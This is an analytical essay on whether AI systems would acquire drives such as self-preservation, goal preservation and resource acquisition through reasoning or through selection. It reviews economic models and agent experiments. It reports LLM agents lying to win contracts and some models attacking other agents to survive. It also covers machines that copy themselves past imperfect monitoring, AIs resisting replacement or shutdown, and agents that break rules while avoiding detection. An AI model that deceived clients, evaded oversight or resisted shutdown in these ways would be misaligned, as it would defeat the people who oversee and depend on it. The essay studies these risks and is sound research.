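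Even goal preservation is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. One reply is that dropping a goal can be an act. An agent that considers this act in advance, as Gallow's does, judges it by its current desires and will usually reject it. The argument is stronger if goals can lapse without the agent choosing to drop them.

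### Power as a wider range of options

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion about convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney's agents also maximise expected utility and have random goals, but their desires about different outcomes need not be independent. Tarsney mainly assumes that any swap of utilities between outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change, so the analysis can't test goal preservation.

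An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between A, B and C. A third of random agents like C best and choose the second position. The rest are indifferent between the positions, so half of them choose the second one. In total, two thirds of the agents choose the second position.

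Tarsney compares four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

| The more powerful position | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| Offers everything the other does, and more | More likely to choose the powerful one |
| Extends the other's options in every direction | Almost certain to choose the powerful one |
| Would offer everything the other does, and more, if some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely to choose the powerful one |
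| Would extend the other's options in every direction if some outcomes swapped places | More likely to choose the powerful one |

Survival fits the first description if we idealise slightly. A surviving agent can get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it assumes that resources help with every possible end.

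But many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three outcomes and hates one | 1 | 0.83 |
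| Agent that likes one outcome and hates three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The entries are expected utilities, with 1 for a liked outcome and 0 for a hated one. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't predict which position a random agent will choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

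The problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want such power, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and none can hope for near-total control, convergence may predict much less.

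Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument about survival, an agent that does nothing gets the same outcome as one that no longer exists. Gallow's agent might care about the difference and might prefer not to exist. Tarsney accepts that an agent could be averse to seeking power, but thinks it is just as likely to be attracted to power if we know nothing about its preferences.

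Neither analysis shows that real AI systems have random goals, and Tarsney says so explicitly. Selection wouldn't produce random goals, because the goals that remain after many generations are those whose bearers left the most copies. This changes what one should expect of each drive.

### Self-preservation and the salmon

The comparison below is an inference from the stability test and some well-known biology. Omohundro, Gallow and Tarsney do not report it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will act on AI systems, but whether he is right is a separate question.

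Selection favours survival only as far as it adds copies. Sockeye salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and they die soon after spawning. Suppose a fish that saves some of its strength leaves 2 surviving offspring and has a 20% chance of breeding again the next year. If offspring also take a year to mature, its type multiplies by 2.2 a year. A type that puts everything into a single spawning and then dies does better if it leaves more than 2.2 surviving offspring. If the fish that saved its strength had a 90% chance of breeding again, the type that spawns once would need more than 2.9. Death after one spawning is therefore more likely to evolve where the journey is so hard that few fish would survive it twice.

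Sterile workers are a more extreme case. Most worker ants never reproduce, and a honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal. Helping the colony can still spread the workers' genes, because the queen's other offspring carry many of them.

A reasoner that wanted only to leave descendants would do what the salmon does, so the salmon isn't evidence that selection conflicts with reasoning about that goal. Selected creatures behave as if they had that goal, and the salmon shows that it is one of the goals for which survival is often dispensable.

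Software may be so easy to copy that survival matters even less. Suppose each copy of a program starts two new copies every day and an operator then deletes the original, so the number of copies doubles daily. A variant always evades deletion, but doing so leaves it time to start only one copy every two days, so its numbers multiply by 1.5 daily. Selection would favour the program that does nothing to protect itself. If operators deleted programs before they could copy themselves, selection would favour the variant that evades deletion.

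### Faithful copying without loyalty

Under selection, goal preservation becomes accurate copying. A type whose offspring often inherit a damaged version of what made it successful will lose to a type that copies itself more carefully. But checking for errors uses up time and energy. Suppose a type can leave 2 offspring, and faulty copies leave none:

| Error checking | Cost in offspring | Faulty copies | Working offspring |
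|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Moderate | 3% | 1% | 1.92 |
| Perfect | 6% | 0% | 1.88 |

Selection favours moderate checking here. Real cells also have enzymes that correct copying errors, but not all of them. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes roughly one mutation per thousand copies of its genome, while many RNA viruses average about one per copy.

Genetic copying can become less accurate even in a species capable of keeping it accurate. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, six had evolved much higher mutation rates by 50,000 generations. Bacteria with poor error correction produce more harmful mutations, but also more of the rare useful ones. When a useful mutation spreads, the poor error correction spreads with it.

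The argument from reasoning instead predicts loyalty to a goal. A chess robot would reject a change that made it lose interest in chess, even if the changed robot would leave more copies. An evolving population has no equivalent of this refusal. If a variant with a different goal leaves 5% more offspring than the original, it grows from 1% of the population to half in about 94 generations.

An individual evolved agent may still defend its own goals. For example, a parent would probably refuse a drug that removed all love for their children. But whether this resistance spreads depends on how many copies of themselves the resisting agents leave, and it can't stop the next generation from having different goals.

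### Resources nobody can use

Selection and rational choice favour the most similar dispositions toward resources, since nearly every organism needs food or energy to reproduce. Both can also favour wasting them. Baker's yeast ferments sugar even when oxygen is available, which yields roughly a tenth of the energy it could get from each molecule but uses up the sugar faster. A cell that used sugar sparingly would mostly leave more for its neighbours, so a payoff maximiser in its place might also ferment it.

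Selection and rational choice make different predictions about whether an agent will take more than it can use. A rational agent stops gathering when the next unit would hinder its goal more than help it. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling anything would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. In a small population, selection can favour gathering more than the agent can use. An animal that gives up 1 unit of food to guard 3 units it can't eat harms a rival as much as one that gives up 1 unit to destroy 3. Such hoarding should therefore spread in the same populations of two or three where destroyers spread. Clear natural examples are hard to find, as they are for spite in general.

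There is better evidence that inherited appetites overshoot when circumstances change. A fox that gets into a henhouse often kills far more hens than it can eat or carry away. In the wild, most prey would have escaped after the first kill, so a tendency to kill whatever is within reach rarely wasted much effort.

### When intelligence isn't worth keeping

Omohundro expects a system to improve itself because a better algorithm will benefit it for as long as it exists. Selection keeps an ability only while its bearers leave more copies than others do, and parasites show how much a lineage can lose. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food that their host has already digested. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that lives in the human body, has about 500 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. Its host supplies many of the substances that other bacteria make for themselves.

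Some of this loss happens for reasons other than saving resources. When a parasite no longer needs a gene, nothing stops harmful mutations from accumulating in it, and bacteria tend to delete DNA anyway. Small populations can even lose useful genes by chance. So there is stronger evidence that selection fails to maintain unused abilities than that it actively removes them.

Selection can also eliminate an ability worth keeping. Suppose an ability lowers the number of offspring by 2% every generation but raises it by 60% in every twentieth generation, when an emergency occurs. Over twenty generations, a type with the ability grows about 7% more than a type without it. But in the nineteen generations before the emergency, the type without it grows 47% more. In a small population, the ability may disappear before the emergency. A reasoner who expected the emergency would keep it. Omohundro is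 right here that selection responds only to current pressures and that reasoning can do better.

The four comparisons come out as follows:

| Drive | Predicted by reasoning | Favoured by selection | Biological evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Survive while this serves the goal | Survive while this adds copies | Salmon die after spawning; most worker ants never breed |
| Goal preservation | Resist changes to the goal | Copy accurately, but let better variants replace the original | Cells correct most copying errors; some *E. coli* populations evolved higher mutation rates |
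| Resource acquisition | Gather what helps with the goal | Gather what adds copies, sometimes including what only deprives rivals | Yeast wastes sugar; foxes kill more hens than they can eat |
| Self-improvement | Improve whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost | Keep only abilities that are currently worth their cost | Parasites have lost guts and genes |

Resource acquisition survives the change best. Self-preservation and self-improvement become conditional on reproduction, and goal preservation hardly survives as a drive at all.

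### Motives that selection adds

Selection also predicts motives missing from the usual list, above all copying as an end in itself. Suppose an AI system spends half its effort making paperclips and half copying itself, and doubles in number every year. A variant that only copies itself triples every year. If one system in a thousand is this variant, its descendants are the majority after 18 years.

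A reasoner might copy itself too. Omohundro's chess robot would break into other machines to do so, because more robots can play more chess. But unlike the triplers, it would stop when another copy took away more chess than it added, and it would never give up chess altogether to make copies faster.

Selection can also produce spite, revenge and favouritism toward kin, as it did in the earlier games. Reasoning can lead an agent to some of these dispositions, as Shulman's example of retribution shows, but only where they serve the agent's goal.

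Natural selection and rational choice predict especially different treatment of kin in AI systems. A reasoning agent would help its copies because they share its goal, and would be just as willing to help an unrelated system with the same goal. If someone changed a copy's goal, the original would have to treat that copy as a potential rival. An agent that had evolved to favour its relatives might keep helping the changed copy and ignore the unrelated system.

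### Telling the two sources apart

A drive that an agent adopts through reasoning should disappear once the agent understands that it no longer serves the goal, while a drive produced by selection can persist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, borrowing a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, says that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. People still crave sugar where it is cheap and harmful, and still want sex when using contraception. These desires once led to more offspring, but they don't depend on anyone believing that they still do.

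Suppose a robot wants only to deliver medicine, and believes it has an 80% chance of succeeding while a newer model would have a 95% chance. It should let its owner replace it, because it values its survival only as a means to delivering the medicine. A robot with an inherited urge to stay in operation would resist.

The test also works in reverse. If staying in operation became useful to a reasoner that had never cared about it, the reasoner would start protecting itself as soon as it noticed. A population without an urge for self-preservation would have to wait for a suitable variant to appear and spread.

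But persistence is weaker evidence than it may seem. The robot might not believe its owner, or it might want survival for its own sake because someone designed it that way. Persistence can also come from habit, as when a person who has worked out a good route to the office still takes it on a day off. A selected drive can also switch off when the situation resembles one that ancestors often faced, as caution apparently does in a spawning salmon. The most informative tests therefore use circumstances new to the agent's lineage that the agent clearly understands.

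### Agents without a single goal

In the argument from reasoning, an agent starts with a final goal and works out the means to it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that evolved agents have no single goal. They have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad act before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Hunger, fear, learned beliefs and social norms are also vicarious selectors, which act in different situations, and nothing combines them into one utility function. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers once they are less hungry that they want to lose weight. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as an advantage, because each selector limits the extremes that another would lead to.

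Heylighen also argues that pursuing a single goal no matter what it takes would be impossible in practice. Chess has about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns in a game, so there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far less orderly than chess. A paperclip maker that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, floods and much else. Each solution could create new problems, as when replacing wood with metal to keep out termites leads to rust. Heylighen concludes that the convergence scenario fails.

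This second argument would also rule out strong chess programs, which can't examine every sequence of moves either. They beat the best human players because they have good ways of judging which moves are worth considering. A system could likewise seek money or computing power because they have often been useful, without listing everything that might go wrong. Heylighen's point does count against treating Tarsney's ideal maximisers as literal descriptions of real agents, but the informal argument for convergence requires only that an agent often notices useful means and takes them.

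The first argument is better, though it doesn't remove the drives. Heylighen holds that competition gave organisms a drive to acquire resources and keep them from others, and traces human struggles for wealth and power to an instinct for dominance. People have many conflicting values and still seek wealth and power. But under this argument, such drives don't have to be derived from any final goal, and other motives can restrain them. Those restraints can fail when the conditions that shaped them change, as when a fox in a henhouse kills more hens than it can eat.

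Heylighen argues that today's language models have none of these drives, because people select the models for usefulness rather than for surviving on their own. This claim is about what selection acts on in AI, and it could be true even if evolved agents did have a single utility function.

Heylighen's account weakens the case for goal preservation more than for any other drive, because an agent with many conflicting values has no single goal to protect. Omohundro would expect such an agent to remove the conflicts if it could rewrite itself, because they waste resources. But the agent would have to decide which values to keep, and its decision would depend on which value was dominant at the time. A dieter who could edit their own appetites might choose differently when hungry than after eating.

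## Models and experiments with populations of AI agents

An AI system that only copies itself will outnumber one that also makes paperclips, if nothing else affects how fast each spreads. But AI systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and customers, so people might be able to contain a variant that favours its own copies. Economists have built models of when that would work, and researchers have begun to run selection experiments on small populations of AI agents.

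### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and more machines. Each firm owns one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software first makes h copies of the machine and the software, then uses any remaining power to make goods for people. Firms seek only profit and can unplug their machines at any time.

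Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce 3 units, and h is 1. It replaces itself and makes 2 units of goods. A copying error then creates a few machines with an h of 1.1, so that a hundred of them leave 110 copies instead of 100. Whether they take over depends on what buyers can see:

- If buyers can read the software, prices can keep the newcomers out. When machines with an h above 1 sell for nothing, a firm that owns one loses money by letting it make extra copies, so the firm cuts its electricity.
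- If buyers can't tell machines apart, the newcomers get as much electricity as the others and spread. In the only stable outcome, there are so many machines that each gets just enough power to replace itself, and people get no goods.
- If buyers see a slightly inaccurate signal of how many copies a machine's maker produced, the only stable outcome is again the one with no goods, however accurate the signal is.

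The third result holds because a small deviation gains more from its higher h than it loses to detection. Suppose the signal is never wrong by more than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. A signal above 1.1 then proves that a machine came from a deviant. Suppose also that buyers destroy every such machine. A deviant with an h of 1.05 is detected 12.5% of the time, so it leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies and dies out. One with an h of 1.01 is detected only 0.5% of the time and leaves 1.005 copies. Halving a deviation halves its advantage but quarters its risk, so a small enough deviation always spreads.

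This depends on large errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the newcomer with an h of 1.01 would be detected 5% of the time and leave 0.96 copies, so buyers could contain it. The theorem also doesn't say how long the takeover takes. In the example, the successful newcomers take about 140 generations to double. If the signal were never wrong by more than 0.01, even the fastest-growing newcomers would take about 14,000. Better monitoring could therefore slow the takeover greatly without ever making the economy stable.

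The machines in this model don't want anything, and every firm chooses rationally. Selection among the machines still leads to an outcome that no firm or consumer would choose.

### Farms that read each other's principles

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned without human control. Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops, and must trade with a farm of the other kind to brew beer. It gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. New farms go to agents in proportion to their investment, and inherit the winning agent's constitution, a short list of written principles. An agent that gives more to people therefore ends up with fewer copies, and unlike generosity to relatives, this giving doesn't benefit other agents of the same type.

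Agents can read a partner's constitution before trading, and can refuse to trade. Visible preferences can reward dispositions that would die out if they were hidden, and Chassang points out that for AI, visibility is a design choice. The analysis compares three types of generous agent:

1. Altruists share with people and trade with anyone. Selfish agents trade with them, invest more and replace them.
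2. Enforcers share and refuse partners who don't. But they don't mind whether a partner enforces the rule, so altruists do as well among them as they do themselves. As altruists accumulate, selfish agents find partners again.
3. Norm enforcers also refuse any partner that lacks their complete set of rules. Every weakening of the rules is then a violation, so a rare newcomer has almost nobody to trade with.

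Norm enforcers therefore pass the stability test, but only in a very large population with a single small invasion. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer. If a share u of the population is selfish, a selfish agent invests u on average and a norm enforcer invests (1 − u)/2. These amounts are equal when u is 1/3, so selfish agents win once they exceed a third of the population, compared with two thirds for norm enforcers.

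This matters when mutations keep occurring in a small population. In a population of ten, a lone selfish agent has a 2.6% chance of taking over from norm enforcers, compared with 0.005% for a lone norm enforcer among selfish agents. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and excludes others only while its own type is a large majority, and otherwise behaves selfishly. If mutations are rare and the only rivals are selfish, the population consists entirely of this type at least half the time.

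Chassang then tested these constitutions with agents run by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. In every round, 40 farms changed hands.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
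| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Norm enforcers refused so many trades that people got hardly any more beer from them than from simple enforcers. The pragmatic version did best, although it wasn't quite the type in the theorem. It gave 30% even to partners that didn't share, and judged the state of the population by how much beer people had received in the previous round. Sharing declined under every constitution, and by the last 20 rounds it had fallen to about 6% under the first three.

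Selection may not have caused all of this decline. The model also revised every constitution after each round, and its instructions encouraged it to add useful facts, especially about which seeds grew best. Because each constitution had room for only ten principles, repeated revision could gradually remove a commitment to sharing even if every farm had the same chance of expanding.

Chassang also acknowledges that it is hard to check whether a published constitution governs an agent's decisions. An agent that displayed one constitution and followed another would be a mimic, like the owner who looks angry but never hits back.

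### An AI that can only cooperate

People may also spread an AI by choosing it. In Ao and Wu (2026), *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the preferences that evolve are the users'. People meet at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when a defector meets a cooperator. Some people are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in utility from mutual cooperation, and the rest are selfish. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

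Each person picks an AI to play for them, and the other player can see which one. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also defect. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, since they would otherwise meet too many defectors. The moral AI lets them show that they will cooperate, and some of them choose it once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

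Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40%. In equilibrium, 70% of them use the moral AI:

| | Average payoff | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Selfish person with unconstrained AI | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Everyone gets a higher payoff than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain the most because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. Conditional cooperators still choose the moral AI because mutual cooperation gives them a utility of 6 rather than 3. If types with higher payoffs spread, conditional cooperators decline to a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects.

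Here, hiding information protects the cooperators. If people can see the other side's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful, and conditional cooperators abandon it once they fall to a third of the population, which stops selection against them. If the AI's constraint instead fails 10% of the time, its users can sometimes defect, which makes it more attractive, and conditional cooperators keep using it until they fall to 15.5% of the population.

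The outcome can be much better if people can refuse to play and refusing gives them less than 3. In one equilibrium, everyone then uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too because they would otherwise have no partners, and both types get 3. But Ao and Wu find other equilibria in which selfish people still do better, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium a society would reach. So the moral AI undermines itself mainly because it has to cooperate with everyone, including those who will exploit it.

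What people reward also matters when AI agents are copied directly. Brennan and colleagues compare agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In a test environment that rewards only completion, copies that always complete the task multiply fastest. If people then use these agents in a setting that rewards good conduct instead of completion in one generation out of 20, the agents last 20 generations on average before all the copies make the wrong choice in the same generation.

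An agent that learns how often each choice is rewarded can avoid this, but later training can undo what it learned. Suppose people have rewarded it 90 times for good conduct and 10 times for completing the task, so it puts the task first 10% of the time. After 80 more rounds that reward only completion, it puts the task first half the time. If people had given it ten times as many rewards of each kind, this change would take 800 rounds.

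### Twenty agents in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a selection experiment on agents that couldn't work out what was being selected. Each population had 20 agents, which all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

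An agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters then applied one of two rules:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 for each token it wrote. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models produce.

Agents that ran out of money left the population. To replace them, the experimenters picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that parent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and never found out how they had done.

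An agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even in the accuracy market, and had to write no more than 100 tokens to break even in the token market. The first agents were far from both. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
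| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition tested rewriting without selection. It had no payments, and each round the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose by 29 points. That rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would help with arithmetic. The rise in the accuracy market therefore can't all be attributed to selection, though accuracy there ended significantly above the neutral level. The token market provides stronger evidence for selection, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting, if anything, raised it.

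The token market never penalised wrong answers, but accuracy still collapsed. The model multiplies large numbers better when it writes out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing also produced more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the neutral condition. Biologists call traits like these correlated traits, and selection on one also changes the other. For example, chicken breeders who selected for fast growth also got birds with weak legs.

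The prompts that evolved in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations", while those from the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, but none of the neutral runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

A payoff maximiser that knew the rules of the token market would also have stopped showing its work, since a guess earned as much as a correct answer. Selection and rational choice therefore favour the same behaviour here. But the maximiser would have guessed from the first round, while the evolved agents still wrote 160 tokens in the last round and lost 60 units on an average problem.

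### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents knew what they were competing for. Two agents bid for a client's contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the private descriptions, counted the bidders' false claims. After bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

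The experiment covered 50 contracts and six models. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the averages across the six models changed as follows:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

The agents' abilities stayed the same, so they won by presenting themselves differently. Rewriting made deception more frequent, but the agents had already been lying in most sessions. The figures also don't show that the extra lies won the contracts, because the agents could have become more persuasive in other ways too.

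When Ying and colleagues told agents to prefer truthful strategies as they reflected, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, though it still deceived in about 40% of turns. Strategies developed when agents were encouraged to deceive worked better on new contracts. Qwen3-Max won all of the new contracts with these strategies and 67% with its honesty-guided ones.

Ying and colleagues did not test their claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and no agent left more copies than another. Testing stability would require adding a few honest bidders to a population of deceptive ones and letting the winners leave copies.

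In the bidding experiment, an agent could connect a lost contract with what it had said and change its approach, but there was no selection between agents. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, agents didn't reason about the market or learn from their losses, and the population changed only because some prompts disappeared. Reasoning and selection both produced behaviour that customers wouldn't want. Telling agents less about how they earn money might slow the changes that come from reasoning, but it wouldn't affect selection.

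### Hundreds of agents that spread by imitation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, combined reasoning and selection. They asked three language models to write strategies for group games, instructing them sometimes to be selfish and sometimes to serve the group. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This design is close to the indirect evolutionary approach, with attitudes in place of inherited preferences.

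The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, users played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each then compared payoffs with another user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Selection was weak. The chance of copying was 50% when payoffs were equal and 52.5% when the other user had done better by a tenth of the possible range. The simulation ran 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.

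There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows.

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

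| | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Group size changes the incentives in the public goods game. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

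Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help because some happen to consist entirely of group-minded players, who then do very well. But random grouping alone wouldn't give them an advantage, since selfish players meet the same mix of partners on average. Playing fewer games per generation should also make lucky groupings matter more, yet the number of games had little effect on the results. Small groups more likely help because many strategies respond to how many others cooperated in the previous round. One selfish player makes a noticeable difference in a group of four, and the others may stop cooperating in response.

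The results for large groups fit the prediction that selection favours payoff maximisation when preferences are hidden and people meet at random. The simulation assumes that users consider only payoffs when they choose an AI. Brand loyalty, the effort of switching or moral objections could slow the spread of selfish agents.

### Survival on a grid

None of those agents had to keep itself alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where they spent energy to move and gained it by finding food. The agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt contained these rules and a warning that an agent without energy would die, but no goal.

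In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model.

In another test, the prompt told agents to collect a treasure. GPT-4o always went for it when the path was safe, but did so a third of the time when the prompt said the only route crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went for the treasure in both versions.

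There are three possible sources for this behaviour:

- **Selection in the simulation** can't explain it. The agents in a run used the same model and the same basic prompt, so there was no inherited difference for selection to act on, even when they reproduced.
- **Reasoning** explains how some agents acted, but not why they wanted to survive. One agent wrote that an attack might be "the only way to survive", which is reasoning about means. In the usual argument for a survival drive, staying alive helps with some other goal, but these agents had none. In the treasure test they did have one, and an agent that wanted only the treasure would have entered the poison zone, since staying out guaranteed failure.
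- **Training text** is the explanation that Masumori and Ikegami favour. People wrote most of what these models learned from, and people have evolved to care about survival. The models could have picked up that concern without having evolved it themselves.

The wish to survive most plausibly comes from training text, but that doesn't explain why the models differed so much. Developers train each model further after it has learned from this text, which could explain some of the differences.

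The attack rate also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game. They take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the added sentence may have led the model to imitate a different kind of story, and a prompt that mentions death and killing already suggests one. They leave open whether the agents had formed goals or were matching patterns. The models they tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

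### Predictions that remain untested

None of these experiments tested whether a disposition produced by selection outlasts its usefulness. The arithmetic market would be a good place to test this. After 25 rounds of charging agents for tokens, the experimenters could start fining them for wrong answers and explain the change to them. An agent that had stopped showing its work because it understood the old rule should start again, but an agent might not if its inherited prompt still included an instruction to leave the work out.

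The experiments also didn't let selection act on most of the drives predicted for advanced AI. The arithmetic agents couldn't avoid removal, take one another's money or make their own copies. Chassang's farms could invest in expansion but couldn't resist being replaced. The agents on the grid could protect themselves and reproduce, but had no inherited differences. Ying and colleagues' agents rewrote their instructions because the experiment required it, so their compliance is weak evidence about whether an agent would defend its goals.

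Inheritance was also limited to prompts, constitutions or a choice of model and attitude, while the models themselves stayed the same. Selection could therefore bring out only what those models could already do. It might have different effects if it also changed the numerical weights that a model learns in training.

Spite would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could let arithmetic agents pay to destroy a rival's money, like the animals that destroyed one another's food, and then replace the poorest agent with a copy of the richest. Spite should spread only in very small populations, and agents that reasoned only about their own money would never adopt it.

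## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, the experimenters decided which prompts to copy, much as a farmer decides which cows to breed. The comparison of drives under selection and under reasoning depends on the assumption that an AI's own behaviour determines how many copies it leaves, as it does for wild bacteria, which nobody breeds. If people choose which systems to copy, selection favours whatever those people want, which might be an AI that lets them switch it off.

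### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and argues that AI systems will meet all of them:

- **Variation:** companies, armies and private users adapt AI agents to different tasks, with different goals and restrictions.
- **Inheritance:** developers build new systems by modifying old ones or by reusing their designs and training data. Systems can also imitate one another, so they don't have to reproduce in the biological sense.
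- **Differential copying:** some systems attract more users and imitators than others.

Web browsers meet these conditions too. Google Chrome spread because people liked its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. Nobody expects browsers to seize power, so meeting these conditions is not enough to show that AI systems will.

Hendrycks adds that competition will weaken human choice. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year may stop checking each one, then stop giving detailed instructions, and eventually let the AI control a bank account and hire staff. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. Once AI systems design their successors, people have even less influence over the next generation, and many generations could pass within minutes.

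In the last step, Hendrycks argues that selection among these systems favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law. Suppose that firms copy agents once a month, in proportion to the profit they bring in. A law-abiding agent brings in 100 a month. The agent that only avoids getting caught brings in the same, except that in one month out of 20 it finds a profitable offence and brings in 140. It averages 102 a month, so it grows from 1% of the population to half in about 230 months.

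The result depends on how often people catch offenders. If they catch a share q and shut those agents down before anyone copies them, the second agent averages 102 − 7q. It loses ground if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. The argument therefore requires weak oversight as well as strong competition.

Hendrycks also expects systems to become harder to switch off, since people will keep a system they depend on. He treats it as true by definition that a system which doesn't preserve itself is less likely to spread. Salmon that die after spawning are a counterexample, but the claim is plausible where operators copy the systems they have kept running longest.

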